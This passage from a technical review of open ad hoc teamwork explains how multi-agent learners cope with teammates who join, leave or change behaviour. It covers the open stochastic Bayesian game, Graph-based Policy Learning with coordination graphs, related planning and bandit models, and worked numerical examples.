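Suppose the learner and its only teammate both have level 1. Two objects remain, one of level 1 and one of level 3, and the learner has time to collect only one. As before, each agent that helps to collect an object earns the object's level. The two agents' levels add up to only 2, so they cannot lift the large object, and the learner should take the small one and earn 1. Then a third agent of level 1 arrives. Together the three can lift the large object and earn 3 each. If both teammates are going to it, the learner should go too. The learner's role has changed even though no agent's type has. It was working alone, and now the other two cannot lift the large object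 without it.

A teammate may also start behaving differently while its type stays the same. One of the hand-written teammates in Rahman and colleagues' experiments considers only objects whose level is no higher than the combined level of all the agents it can see. With two agents on the grid, the combined level is too low for the large object, so the teammate ignores it. When a third agent arrives, the teammate may head straight for that object. Until then, a model in which this teammate never goes to large objects would have fit all of its behavior.

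Going to the large object is also riskier with the larger team, because both teammates now have to come. If each comes with probability $q$, independently of the other, going to the large object is worth $3q^2$ on average. That is better than going to the small object only if $q$ is above about 0.58. The threshold was one third in the earlier example, where one teammate of level 2 was enough.

A learner might identify its team at the start and then follow a stored policy for that team. If the policy was right for two agents of level 1, the learner will keep collecting small objects after the third arrives, while its teammates wait beside the large one. Storing more policies helps only if the learner also notices when to switch. It would also need many policies, because ten types and one to four teammates give 1,000 combinations. In a closed team the learner has to identify the combination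 only once, but an open team may pass through several in a single episode.

Choosing again at every step is better than committing to one policy, but it still assumes that the team stays the same. Nigam's algorithm, GPAT, has a library of policies trained with different teams. At each step it compares the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Each value is a forecast of rewards with one particular team for the rest of the episode, so it can be wrong if a member leaves two steps later.

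Even an exact best response to the agents now present can be the wrong policy. In the earlier example, before the third agent arrives, the learner can take the small object, worth 1, or wait beside the large object, which yields 3 if another agent arrives in time and both teammates help. If the chance of that is more than one in three, the learner should wait, even though the best response to the present team is to take the small object. To choose well, the learner needs some idea of the open process, the rule that determines when agents enter and leave and which types arrive.

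### Unchanging types

The last section used Bayes' rule to update the learner's belief from all of a teammate's actions since the start, assuming they all came from one type. After the teammate switches type, its earlier actions are evidence about a type it no longer has, so the learner's belief is out of date for a while.

In Ravula and colleagues' test game, a team can lose because the learner is slightly late to notice that its teammate has switched targets. Two predators on a grid, the learner and its teammate, have to catch one of several stationary prey. The teammate's type is the prey it is chasing, and this can change during the game. A predator next to a prey can choose to capture it, but then has to stay there until the end, and the capture succeeds only if both predators choose the same prey. Suppose the teammate switches from one prey to another, but the learner, relying on old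 evidence, chooses to capture the first. Once the teammate chooses the second, the team has failed, even if the learner realizes its mistake one step later.

Past work commonly assumed that teammates keep the same type throughout a task. Ravula and colleagues write that all of it did, which is a little too strong, since they cite one exception themselves and the stochastic Bayesian game allows types to change between steps. Some work on open teams still makes this assumption. Rahman and colleagues' formal model permits changes of type, but their experiments assume that each agent keeps its type from the moment it enters until it leaves. A change of type is much like one agent leaving and another replacing it, except that the learner doesn't see anyone leave.

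The assumption that a teammate's type never changes is hard to violate formally, because "chase the first prey for 20 steps, then the second" counts as a single type. But a learner whose list contains only "chase the first prey" and "chase the second prey" has no type that matches this teammate.

### Where teams change in practice

The best evidence comes from road traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a large set of 9.1-second recordings from its cars' sensors. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in these short clips, other road users enter and leave the scene or disappear behind something. Yet most of the traffic simulators it reviews assume a fixed set of agents for the whole scene.

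*Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl, 2025) simulates 30 seconds of traffic from a one-second recording. In a simulator that only moves the original vehicles, the road ends up empty because those vehicles gradually drop out of range of the main car, which then drives into streets with no simulated traffic. The paper's own simulator keeps the road busy by removing vehicles that leave and adding new ones.

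For ad hoc teamwork, this is evidence only about membership, because the simulators imitate traffic rather than train a car to cooperate, and drivers with different destinations share a goal only loosely. "Leaving" here means leaving the area around one car, but this is the relevant kind of membership for that car because it has to respond to nearby vehicles.

The case against assuming a closed team in rescue work rests mostly on argument. Ravula and colleagues imagine a disaster in which nobody has time to reprogram the robots already in the area, and Nigam imagines robots from several organisations that search in different ways. Both scenarios are good reasons to expect unfamiliar teammates, and Ravula and colleagues add that teammates may change their behaviour in search and rescue. Neither paper tests a learner in a rescue operation, and Nigam's formal model keeps the team fixed. Rahman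 and colleagues expect the number of robots in a rescue to change, but their experiments are in simulated games.

Warehouses are a plausible but less well-supported case. A warehouse that buys robots from several makers may be unable to coordinate them in advance. Barrett and Stone's *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* links this difficulty to the growing number of companies building robots. Robots also leave the working team temporarily to charge. However, an operator that schedules all its robots centrally knows which are in service and can tell the others, so they would have notice of changes in the team's size.

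Robots that fail mid-task can break any of the closed-team assumptions. A robot that loses a sensor but keeps working has changed type. One that leaves for repair reduces the team's size, unless a spare replaces it, in which case only the membership changes. Saleh Abadi and colleagues simulate a mild version of this, in which firefighters may leave when they run out of fire suppressant. The 2017 survey adds examples from computing, such as wireless networks that devices form among themselves without fixed equipment.

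### Where a closed team is a fair model

Some teams are closed. In the card game Hanabi, the same players stay from start to finish, and the game ends if one leaves. The two pilots of an airliner normally stay together for the whole flight. For such teams, a learner that prepares for arrivals spends training time on situations it will never meet. A closed model also lets the designer reduce the problem to a single-agent one and, if the list of types includes the true ones, guarantees that predictions become accurate.

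The closed-team assumption can also be a fair approximation for a team that does change, if the episodes are short. If the chance that somebody joins or leaves is 1 in 1,000 at each step, about 95% of 50-step episodes will pass without a change, but only about 61% of 500-step episodes will. So the designer should compare the length of an episode with how often the team changes, and consider how much a single change would hurt performance.

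The traffic simulators seem to fit this pattern. On a standard nine-second test with a maximum score of 1, Yang and colleagues' simulator scored 0.751 for realism, while two simulators that only move the original vehicles scored 0.752 and 0.760. Allowing for arrivals and departures gave no advantage over nine seconds but made a large difference over 30. The short test is weak evidence for closed models because existing benchmarks focus on the vehicles present at the start, so handling new ones adds little to the score.

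Players can change type even when the team's membership is fixed. In Hanabi, the rules keep the same players for the whole game, but one may begin by taking a colour hint to mean "discard" and, after a serious mistake, start taking it to mean "play".

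## How is the problem defined when agents can enter and leave?

In their 2021 conference paper, *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman and colleagues introduced the open stochastic Bayesian game, which extends the stochastic Bayesian game to teams that agents can enter and leave. They revised the model in a longer 2023 paper.

The open game has the same states, actions, types and rewards as the closed one. But the set $N$ contains every agent that could appear, and the agents present at step $t$ form a subset $N_t$.

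### Joint actions when some agents are absent

In the closed game, a joint action is a list with one place for each player, so an absent player would leave a gap. The open game uses a set of pairs instead, each consisting of an agent and its action. The joint agent-action space $A_N$ contains every such set in which no agent has two different actions:

$$A_N = \{a \subseteq N \times A : (i,x) \in a \text{ and } (i,y) \in a \text{ imply } x = y\}$$

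Suppose there are two possible agents, 1 and 2, and each can wait (W) or collect (C). The space then has nine members:

- **Nobody present:** $\varnothing$
- **Only agent 1 present:** $\{(1,W)\}$, $\{(1,C)\}$
- **Only agent 2 present:** $\{(2,W)\}$, $\{(2,C)\}$
- **Both present:** $\{(1,W),(2,W)\}$, $\{(1,W),(2,C)\}$, $\{(1,C),(2,W)\}$, $\{(1,C),(2,C)\}$

A closed team of two has only the last four, in which both agents are present. In an open team, each agent can also be absent, so the joint agent-action space has $(|A|+1)^{|N|}$ members. Foraging has six actions, which gives 16,807 joint agent-actions for five possible agents, against 7,776 for a closed team of five. The definition allows an empty team, but an episode is only of interest while the learner is present. If agent 1 is the learner in the two-agent example, six of the nine joint agent-actions meet that condition.

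### How the team changes

The model writes types in the same way. The joint agent-type $\theta = \{(2,\text{cooperative}), (3,\text{solitary})\}$ means that the teammates present are agents 2 and 3, and that they have those types. In Rahman and colleagues' 2023 version, the transition function is

$$P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),$$

the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next joint agent-type is $\theta'$. Since $\theta'$ includes only the agents present, it settles both who will be on the team at the next step and what types they will have. Adding up $P$ over all next states $s'$ leaves the probability of each possible next team. That is the open process.

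The 2021 version left out $\theta$ as an input, so the next types could depend only on the current state and actions. This is a problem if teammates are supposed to keep their types, because each next type must then depend on the current one. The 2023 version solves this by adding $\theta$. Making types part of the state instead would reveal them to the learner, which sees the state.

### One time step

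An episode starts with a random draw of the first state and the first set of agents, with their types. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Every teammate present chooses an action, with probabilities that depend on the state, the agents present and its own type.
2. At the same time, the learner chooses an action based on its history $H_t$, which contains the states up to now and everybody's earlier actions.
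3. The learner receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. Teammates' rewards do not appear in the model.
4. The transition function determines the next state, the next set of agents and their types.

Suppose the learner (agent 1) and agent 2 both have level 1 and stand next to an object of level 3. Agent 2 tries to collect it while the learner waits, so the joint agent-action is $\{(1,W),(2,C)\}$ and neither agent receives a reward. The transition function then adds agent 3, also of level 1, on the far side of the grid. The learner can see agent 3's position and level, but not whether it tends to cooperate. From the next step, a joint agent-action has three pairs, and the three agents can collect the object if they work together.

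### What the learner tries to maximise

The learner should choose the action with the highest expected return given its history:

$$\bar{Q}_{\pi}(H, a^i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, H_t = H,\ a^i_t = a^i\right]$$

Here $a^i$ is the learner's action now and $\pi$ is the policy it follows afterwards. The expectation averages over the teammates' possible types, their actions, and all future arrivals and departures, so the value of waiting beside a heavy object accounts for the chance that a third lifter will arrive. An optimal policy has the highest $\bar{Q}$ for every history and action.

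In the 2021 paper, the action value depends on the current state $s$ rather than on $H$. The state is not enough when types are hidden, because very different behaviour can lead to the same state. In the earlier example, the large object gives a reward of 2 if both agents go to it, and the small one always gives 1. The cooperative type goes to the large object with probability 0.9 and the solitary type with probability 0.2. The learner initially treats the two types as equally likely.

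Suppose the grid looks the same at the start of the second pair, whatever the teammate did at the first. If the teammate went to the large object, the learner's belief that it is cooperative is now 0.82, and joining it is worth about 1.55. If the teammate went to the small one, the belief is 1/9 and joining is worth 0.56. A value that depends only on the state must be the same in both cases, and their average is 1.1. The learner would then join every time and earn 1.1 on average. A learner that uses the history joins only if the teammate went to the large object, and averages 1.30.

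The learner in the 2021 paper already had a network with a memory of each teammate's past behavior, so the 2023 change corrected the problem definition more than the method.

Openness also changes what the learner should do with the history. Let $b_t(\theta)$ be its belief that the current joint agent-type is $\theta$. After a step it becomes

$$b_{t+1}(\theta') \propto \sum_{\theta} b_t(\theta) \left[\prod_j \pi(a_j \mid s, \theta_j)\right] P(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),$$

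where the product covers the teammates present. This is Bayes' rule with an extra factor for changes to the team. If types last from entry to exit and have no effect on who comes and goes, the update is simple. The learner applies the ordinary rule to teammates who stay, drops those who leave, and gives each newcomer the prior. If the teammate that went to the small object leaves and another replaces it, the belief should go from 1/9 back to one half.

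### The open process in the experiments

Rahman and colleagues used timers to control when teammates leave and return in two of their three games. In foraging, a teammate stays for 15 to 25 steps, drawn at random, and then waits 10 to 20 steps before it can return. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so every teammate present at the start leaves at least once if the episode runs to full length. In the second game, Wolfpack, hunters surround moving prey in 200-step episodes. Teammates stay for 25 to 35 steps and wait 15 to 25. The foraging times are shorter because those episodes can finish early, and with longer stays the team might not change.

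A returning teammate gets a newly drawn type, with all types equally likely. The learner should therefore treat agent 2 as a new teammate when it comes back, even though it keeps the same number.

The timers make departures partly predictable. A foraging teammate never leaves in its first 14 steps. After 20 steps, its total stay can only be 21 to 25 steps, so it has a one in five chance of leaving at the next step. The learner's input contains positions and levels but no timers, so the learner would have to count the steps itself.

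In the third game, FortAttack, guards defend a fort against attackers, and an agent leaves only when an opponent shoots it. It can return after waiting up to 80 steps, and the wait is longer if the shooter was closer. The learner therefore affects which agents are present by shooting attackers. The model allows for this because $P$ depends on the joint agent-action.

The limit on team size is also part of the open process. Training limits teams to three agents, including the learner, so the learner could learn that a team of three never grows, which is false in the tests, where the limit is five. A policy that is optimal for one open process need not work well in another.

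### What stays fixed

The pool of possible agents is finite but can be as large as the designer likes, so the limit matters little for the definition. However, the foraging and Wolfpack tests never had more than five agents at once.

The set of types is also finite, whereas in the closed game a type could be any program that read the full history. In the open game, a teammate's policy depends on the current state, the agents present and its type. To represent a teammate that learns during the episode, the designer would have to include its memory in the state or let its type change. The transition function allows the type to change, but in the 2021 experiments each teammate kept its type from entry to exit. The 2023 paper makes the same assumption and notes that teammates whose behaviour changes might need more complex models.

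The rule for how agents enter and leave is fixed. Arrivals can depend on the state and the agents' actions, but the model does not cover a rule that changes halfway through training unless the state records the change.

### Planning for one agent

Planning researchers had studied changing teams before this. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) models a firefighting unit whose neighbours leave when they run out of water or chemicals and return once they have refilled. The units have no radio contact and cannot see each other's supplies. No new agents join the team.

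Their model keeps an absent agent in the joint action and assumes that it does nothing. The rest of the model can then stay the same, but as they point out, an agent that has left can't be distinguished from one that has chosen not to act. The open stochastic Bayesian game does distinguish them. In its notation, $\{(1,C)\}$ means that agent 2 is absent, and $\{(1,C),(2,W)\}$ means that it is present and waiting.

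Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a reactive planner and a predictive one. The reactive planner detects a departure only after it happens. If a fire that two units are fighting stops shrinking, the planner gradually shifts its belief towards states in which the other unit has run out of supplies. The predictive planner first learns how quickly its neighbours use up their supplies, so it can save its own for when a partner is available. With five agents, the predictive planner's team earned an average of 103.7, against 87.5 for the reactive planner's. In a two-agent test where fires could spread, the figures were almost identical, at 14.71 and 14.68.

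The paper reports an improvement over earlier methods that ignore openness, but its tests do not really measure this, because no baseline was a similar planner that assumed its neighbours would stay. The baselines were units that did nothing, acted at random, or fought a random fire whenever they had supplies. The comparison between the two planners is better evidence, and it suggests that predicting departures helps more in larger teams.

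Much like ad hoc teamwork, the formal model takes the viewpoint of one agent that does not control the others. But the planner assumes it knows how its neighbours reason, and in the tests every unit used the same planning method. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explicitly set ad hoc teamwork aside. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) points out that, unlike the fully observable open game, their framework does not require the planner to see what other agents do, so it still works when smoke hides them. Rahman and colleagues' partially observable extension also drops this requirement.

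### Agent, task and frame openness

Agent openness has received more attention than task or frame openness, as Saleh Abadi and colleagues note in *PLATO*.

The open stochastic Bayesian game represents agent openness through the changing set $N_t$. It can represent frame openness, a change in an agent's goals or capabilities, as a change of type, although the experiments exclude this. It can represent task openness only if the designer defines the actions so that new tasks don't add new ones. In foraging, "collect" works on any object next to the agent, so a new apple changes only the state. In *PLATO*'s wildfires, each fire has its own "suppress" action, so a new fire adds an action, which the game can't represent because its action set is fixed.

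*PLATO* handles agents entering and leaving by rebuilding the game at every step from the agents and tasks currently present, with no upper limit on either. Its formal definition specifies how the game changes after an agent leaves, but has no separate component for the probability that an agent leaves. An open stochastic Bayesian game includes that probability in $P$.

*PLATO*'s main test compared learned policies for firefighting crews. On a 4 by 4 grid with no openness, *PLATO* tied with two of the three other learning methods at 12.00. In the hardest setting, where fires spread and ignite at random and firefighters often have to wait to refill, it scored 149 and the best other method scored 81. Agent and task openness varied together across the settings, so the scores do not show how much of the advantage came from coping with absent firefighters. The method can accept any number of agents,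 but the researchers kept the same team even when they moved a trained crew to an unfamiliar grid.

### The open decentralised process

A Dec-POMDP can be opened in a similar way. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, build on a model from 2017, the open Dec-POMDP, in which a population of $n$ agents supplies the group active at each step. Its dynamics are

$$\phi(s', o', I' \mid a, s, I),$$

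the probability of the next state $s'$, the active agents' observations $o'$ and the next active group $I'$, given the current state, group and joint action. *TANDEM* adds task openness by recording the current tasks in the state and letting them determine which actions are available.

Like $P$, $\phi$ determines which agents will be present next. But it contains no types, because the training algorithm sets every agent's policy and no agent has to infer how a stranger behaves. An agent that leaves also keeps its history and resumes it on return, whereas a returning teammate in Rahman and colleagues' experiments has a new type. Because *TANDEM* and *PLATO* train all the agents together, neither is a method for ad hoc teamwork. Their results are evidence about how jointly trained agents cope with absences.

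During training, many methods use a critic, a network that sees the full state and estimates returns, but the agents must act without it afterwards. To address this, *TANDEM* makes a second estimate from only what an agent can see. It trains the agent on this local estimate unless the two estimates disagree about whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, in which case it also gives the full-state estimate some weight.

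Saleh Abadi and colleagues report that this correction matters most under openness. In one open wildfire setting, removing it lowered the score from 290.1 to 272.6. In another, where fires spread and ignited at different rates, the score was 306.6 with the correction and 309.8 without it, but the difference was not significant. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the evidence for the claim is weak.

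### Bandits without a fixed pool

All of these models except *PLATO*'s draw their agents from a finite pool. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) drops this assumption in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. Agents repeatedly choose among options, called arms, and learn from the rewards, with no grid or other state to track. Earlier work on open bandits either drew the active agents from a pool of bounded size or assumed that an arm was equally good for every agent. Xu allows almost any pattern of arrivals and departures, as long as at least one agent is always present, and lets an arm's average reward differ between agents.

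If $\mu_m^i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ for agent $m$ and $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the set of agents present, the value of the arm to the group is

$$V_t(i) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_t} \mu_m^i.$$

Suppose two agents are present. The first arm gives them average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.5. The first arm is better for the group, with a total of 1.1 against 0.9. Then a third agent arrives, who gets an average of 0.1 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second. The second arm is now better, with a total of 1.5 against 1.2, even though the original two agents' average rewards from each arm are the same as before.

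Xu therefore measures regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm, against the arm that is best for the agents present in each round:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}_t} \frac{V_t(i_t^*) - V_t(a_m(t))}{|\mathcal{M}_t|},$$

where $i_t^*$ is the best arm in round $t$ and $a_m(t)$ is agent $m$'s choice. If all three agents in the example stay with the first arm, the regret grows by 0.3 per round.

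A new agent may bring estimates of its own rewards. The regret bound for Xu's first method has one term proportional to the accumulated error in these estimates and another for what the agents must learn after arriving. In the hardest cases, no method can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. If one arm eventually stays best by a clear margin, the agents can settle on it and stop losing reward.

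Xu's setting is not ad hoc teamwork either. The agents share all their information and follow the same rule, so although a newcomer changes which arm the group should choose, the others never have to guess what it will do.

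## How can one learner choose actions for teams of any size?

To choose well in an open stochastic Bayesian game, the learner has to predict the next action of each unfamiliar teammate, even as the team changes, and estimate the value of every combination of actions (the joint action value). Rahman and colleagues introduced Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) together with the game in 2021. GPL does both tasks, using a vector of numbers for each agent as a stand-in for its hidden type.

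### A type vector for each agent

At every step, GPL splits the state into information about the surroundings and information about each agent. In foraging, the surroundings $u_t$ are the positions and levels of the objects, and an agent's own information $x_j^t$ is its position and level. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then updates the vector of each agent present:

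$$v_j^t = \mathrm{LSTM}(u_t, x_j^t, v_j^{t-1})$$

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common kind of recurrent network. The program uses the same network for every agent but keeps a separate memory vector for each. If agent 3 leaves and agents 4 and 5 arrive, the program deletes agent 3's vector and adds two vectors of zeros. A returning teammate also starts from zeros, which suits Rahman and colleagues' experiments because returning teammates have newly drawn types.

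Unlike a Bayesian learner, GPL needs no list of hypothesised types, but its predictions are not guaranteed to become correct. The network takes states as input, not actions, so some evidence about a teammate never reaches the teammate's vector. In foraging, for example, the grid looks the same whether a teammate waited or tried to lift an object and failed.

GPL trains two such recurrent networks, one to predict actions and one to estimate values, so that the two kinds of training do not interfere.

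### Predicting actions with a graph neural network

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. In GPL, each agent is a node and an edge joins every pair of agents. A graph neural network updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. A simple version has two steps:

$$m_{k \to j} = f(v_j, v_k), \qquad v_j' = g\Big(v_j, \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to j}\Big)$$

The function $f$ computes a message from agent $k$ to agent $j$, and $g$ combines agent $j$'s own vector with the sum of the messages it receives. Both are small neural networks. *PACT* (2025), a later method for ad hoc teamwork, also gives vectors to the edges and to the graph as a whole.

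Every edge uses the same $f$ and every node the same $g$, so a new agent adds a node and some edges but no weights. The sum also doesn't depend on the order of the agents. These two properties avoid both problems with fixed input slots, where some weights are never properly trained and the same situation can produce different inputs.

The messages help predict, for example, the foraging teammate that ignores objects too heavy for the agents it can see. Suppose each agent's vector is just its level, $f$ passes on the sender's level, and $g$ adds the messages to the agent's own level. With two level 1 agents, the result is 2. When a third level 1 agent arrives, the same functions give 3, and a further layer could use this to predict that the teammate will now head for a level 3 object.

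Shared weights let the network process a larger team, but its predictions may be poor. If training teams have at most three agents, each sum contains at most two messages. In a team of nine, each sum contains eight, so $g$ may receive values far outside its training range.

After the messages, another small network turns each teammate's vector into a probability $q_j(a_j)$ for each action. GPL treats the teammates' choices as independent once it has these predictions:

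$$q(a_{-i}) = \prod_{j \neq i} q_j(a_j)$$

Treating teammates' action choices as independent is often reasonable, because teammates act simultaneously and the messages already account for how one agent's situation affects another's. It fails if two teammates share a convention that the learner has not yet identified. For example, if they always go the same way, with left and right equally likely, GPL will still assign a probability of one half to them going different ways.

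### Splitting the joint action value

GPL estimates the joint action value with a coordination graph, which writes it as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j(a_j) + \sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k)$$

All the terms, including those for pairs of teammates, are in units of the learner's return. They depend on the state through the type vectors. One network produces the single-agent terms from agent $j$'s vector and the learner's. A second network takes the same two vectors and produces a matrix $M_j$ with one column per action. The pairwise term is the dot product of one column from $M_j$ and one from $M_k$, so the second network runs once per agent rather than once per pair.

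The earlier choice between two objects fits this form exactly. The learner's single-agent term is 1 for "small" and 0 for "large", and the pairwise term is 2 if both agents choose "large" and 0 otherwise.

Other tables would give the same totals. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that single-agent terms can be merged into pairwise ones. Here the 1 for "small" could move into the two pairwise entries in which the learner chooses "small". An individual term therefore does not reliably measure what an agent contributed.

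### From joint values to one action

The learner controls only its own action $a_i$, so it averages the joint action value over its teammates' predicted actions:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(s,a) \prod_{j \neq i} q_j(a_j)$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so GPL can average each term separately. Take the pairwise term for the learner and teammate $j$. It does not depend on what the other teammates do, and the probabilities of their actions add up to 1, so they drop out. Only $\sum_{a_j} q_j(a_j)\, Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$ remains. A term for two teammates needs the probability of their two actions together, which under independence is the product of two predictions. Applying this to every term gives

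$$\begin{aligned}\bar{Q}(s,a_i) = {} & Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{a_j} q_j(a_j)\big[Q_j(a_j) + Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\big] \\ & + \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \neq i}} \sum_{a_j,a_k} q_j(a_j)\, q_k(a_k)\, Q_{jk}(a_j,a_k).\end{aligned}$$

The formula holds for any number of teammates, and it saves a lot of computation. Five agents with six actions each have $6^5 = 7{,}776$ joint actions. They form ten pairs with 36 entries each, so the coordination graph needs only 360 pairwise entries and 30 single ones. With ten agents, there are about 60 million joint actions, and the graph needs 1,680 entries in total.

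Much of the formula has no effect on the learner's immediate choice. The terms that involve only teammates are the same for every $a_i$, so they cancel when the learner compares its own actions. What decides the choice is

$$Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{a_j} q_j(a_j)\, Q_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

The independence assumption is not needed for this part. It affects the overall value, which GPL uses in training.

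Rahman and colleagues also considered a learner that assumes its teammates will do whatever is best for it. In the two-object example, this learner would go to the large object every time, even with a teammate that almost never goes there.

### Training and credit

GPL has two losses, which are measures of error that training reduces. The loss for action prediction is

$$L_{\text{agent}} = -\sum_{j \neq i} \log q_j(a_j^t),$$

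which is large when a teammate does something the network considered unlikely. The loss for values is

$$L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - y_t\big)^2, \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a_i} \bar{Q}(s_{t+1},a_i).$$

This compares the value of the joint action the agents took with the target $y_t$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A slowly updated copy of the value network computes $y_t$ so that the target doesn't shift too quickly. The target is based on the agents present at step $t+1$, so over many episodes the values can come to reflect agents joining and leaving.

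Ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, would attribute the whole outcome to the learner's own action. In the two-object example, with equal numbers of cooperative and solitary teammates, going to the large object earns 2 in 55% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the average is 1.1 but no single outcome is close to it. GPL records the two cases separately, as 2 if the teammate comes and 0 if it does not, and neither figure is noisy. With a new teammate, only the prediction of whether it will come has to change. The large object is worth 1.8 if the teammate comes with probability 0.9, and 0.4 if the probability is 0.2.

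The separation is less complete in longer tasks because joint action values include later rewards that depend on the teammates' types. The value network therefore also receives type vectors.

Shared weights also let the learner learn from interactions between other agents. In FortAttack, a game in which guards defend a fort, a teammate shooting a nearby attacker raises the pairwise value of that shot for every guard, including the learner. Rahman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 during training between this value and the learner's return. This correlation is weak evidence of causation, because it was the highest among several measures they tried and both quantities would tend to rise during training.

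### A lift that needs three agents

The sum of single and pairwise terms cannot represent every reward. Suppose three agents of level 1 can lift a level 3 object only together, which earns the learner 3. Let $F(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ be the reward, where $x_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ lifts and 0 otherwise, and compute

$$\begin{aligned}&F(1,1,1) - F(1,1,0) - F(1,0,1) - F(0,1,1) \\ &\quad + F(1,0,0) + F(0,1,0) + F(0,0,1) - F(0,0,0).\end{aligned}$$

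A term that depends only on agents 1 and 2 has the same value whether or not agent 3 lifts, and those two cases always appear with opposite signs, so the term cancels. All other single-agent and pairwise terms cancel for the same reason, and any sum of them gives 0. The three-agent lift gives 3, so no pairwise tables can match it.

This matters only if it changes what the learner does. Suppose the learner can instead take a small object worth 1. Training finds the tables with the smallest squared error, weighted by how often each combination of actions occurs. Assume that the learner explores at random, that its teammates' types are independent of each other, and that the networks fit as well as pairwise terms allow. If a teammate goes to the large object with probability $m$ on average in training, and the two current teammates go with probabilities $q_2$ and $q_3$, the estimated advantage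 of the large object over the small one is wrong by

$$-3(q_2 - m)(q_3 - m).$$

The error is zero if either teammate behaves like the average one. The learner overrates the large object if one teammate is more reliable than average and the other less, and underrates it if both are more reliable or both are less.

The table gives the advantage of the large object when cooperative and solitary types are equally common. The solitary type goes to the large object with probability 0.2. The cooperative type goes with probability 0.9 in the first two columns of figures and always goes in the last two.

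| Teammates | True (0.9) | Estimated (0.9) | True (always) | Estimated (always) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative | 1.43 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1.52 |
| One of each | −0.46 | −0.09 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Two solitary | −0.88 | −1.25 | −0.88 | −1.36 |

When the cooperative type goes with probability 0.9, every estimate has the right sign, so the learner always chooses correctly. When that type always goes, the learner wrongly goes to the large object with a mixed team and earns 0.6 on average instead of 1. Further training might correct this, because the learner's choices change which combinations are most common, and pairwise terms can represent the right choice here.

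In other tasks they can't. Suppose the team shares the reward, the large object is worth 2 and needs only two lifters, and the learner can again collect a small object worth 1. If exactly one teammate is going to the large object, the learner should join it, because the team gets 2 instead of 1. If both are going, the learner should take the small object, and the team gets 3 instead of 2. If neither is going, it should also take the small one.

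With pairwise terms, the estimated advantage of joining is a constant plus a separate contribution from each teammate. The advantages with no teammate and with both teammates must then have the same sum as the two advantages with one teammate. The true sums are −2 and 2, so the learner will make the wrong choice in at least one of these situations. Seeing where all the teammates are heading would not help GPL, because each of the learner's pairwise terms uses information about only one teammate. The problem does not arise under the reward rule in Rahman and colleagues' foraging game, where the learner earns 2 from the large object even if its help was unnecessary.

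### Evidence from small games

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on one-shot games with six agents, with all joint actions equally common in training. In one game, the team earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. Every network that split the value into smaller terms gave the highest value to sending no telegrams. The best pairwise fit assigns about 5.6 to no telegrams and 3.0 to a single telegram, instead of the true values of 0 and 6. A learner using these values would therefore stay silent if it expected its five teammates to do so.

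The poor fit did less harm in a game that rewards agents for splitting evenly between two actions. The pairwise network estimated the values somewhat inaccurately but ranked all 64 joint actions correctly.

Larger terms were not always better. In a third game, the team earns 6 if everyone chooses the first of three actions, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise. The network with terms for all pairs found the best joint action, but the one with terms for all groups of three did not. Neither did a network with a separate output for each of the 729 joint actions, in the training time allowed.

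*Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a pairwise network's poor fit at one step can change the decision made a step earlier. In its example, the first of four players chooses between two branches. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if all four players then choose action B, and at most 0.3 otherwise. No pairwise sum fits the rewards in the second branch. The pairwise network estimated the value of four Bs at 5.89, so the first player chose the branch worth 7. The players had acted at random throughout training and tried every combination, so lack of experience did not cause the error.

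One possible remedy is to add terms for groups of three agents. For five agents with six actions each, this would add 2,160 entries, still far fewer than the 7,776 in a full joint table. *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices* (2020) also uses groups larger than pairs, but its groups are made up of parts of a single agent's action. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) presents the pairwise form as a compromise, because simpler terms represent fewer functions but generalise better from limited data.

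Kang and colleagues instead pass the pairwise terms through a non-linear network, which valued four Bs at 8.02 and chose the better branch. GPL could not simply adopt this network, because its fast method of averaging over teammates' actions works only when the terms are just added together. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise form can reduce returns for some reward functions, and suggest learning the structure of the graph. But their graph already joins every pair, so changing which pairs it joins would not add the missing three-agent term.

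### Cooperative game theory and CIAO

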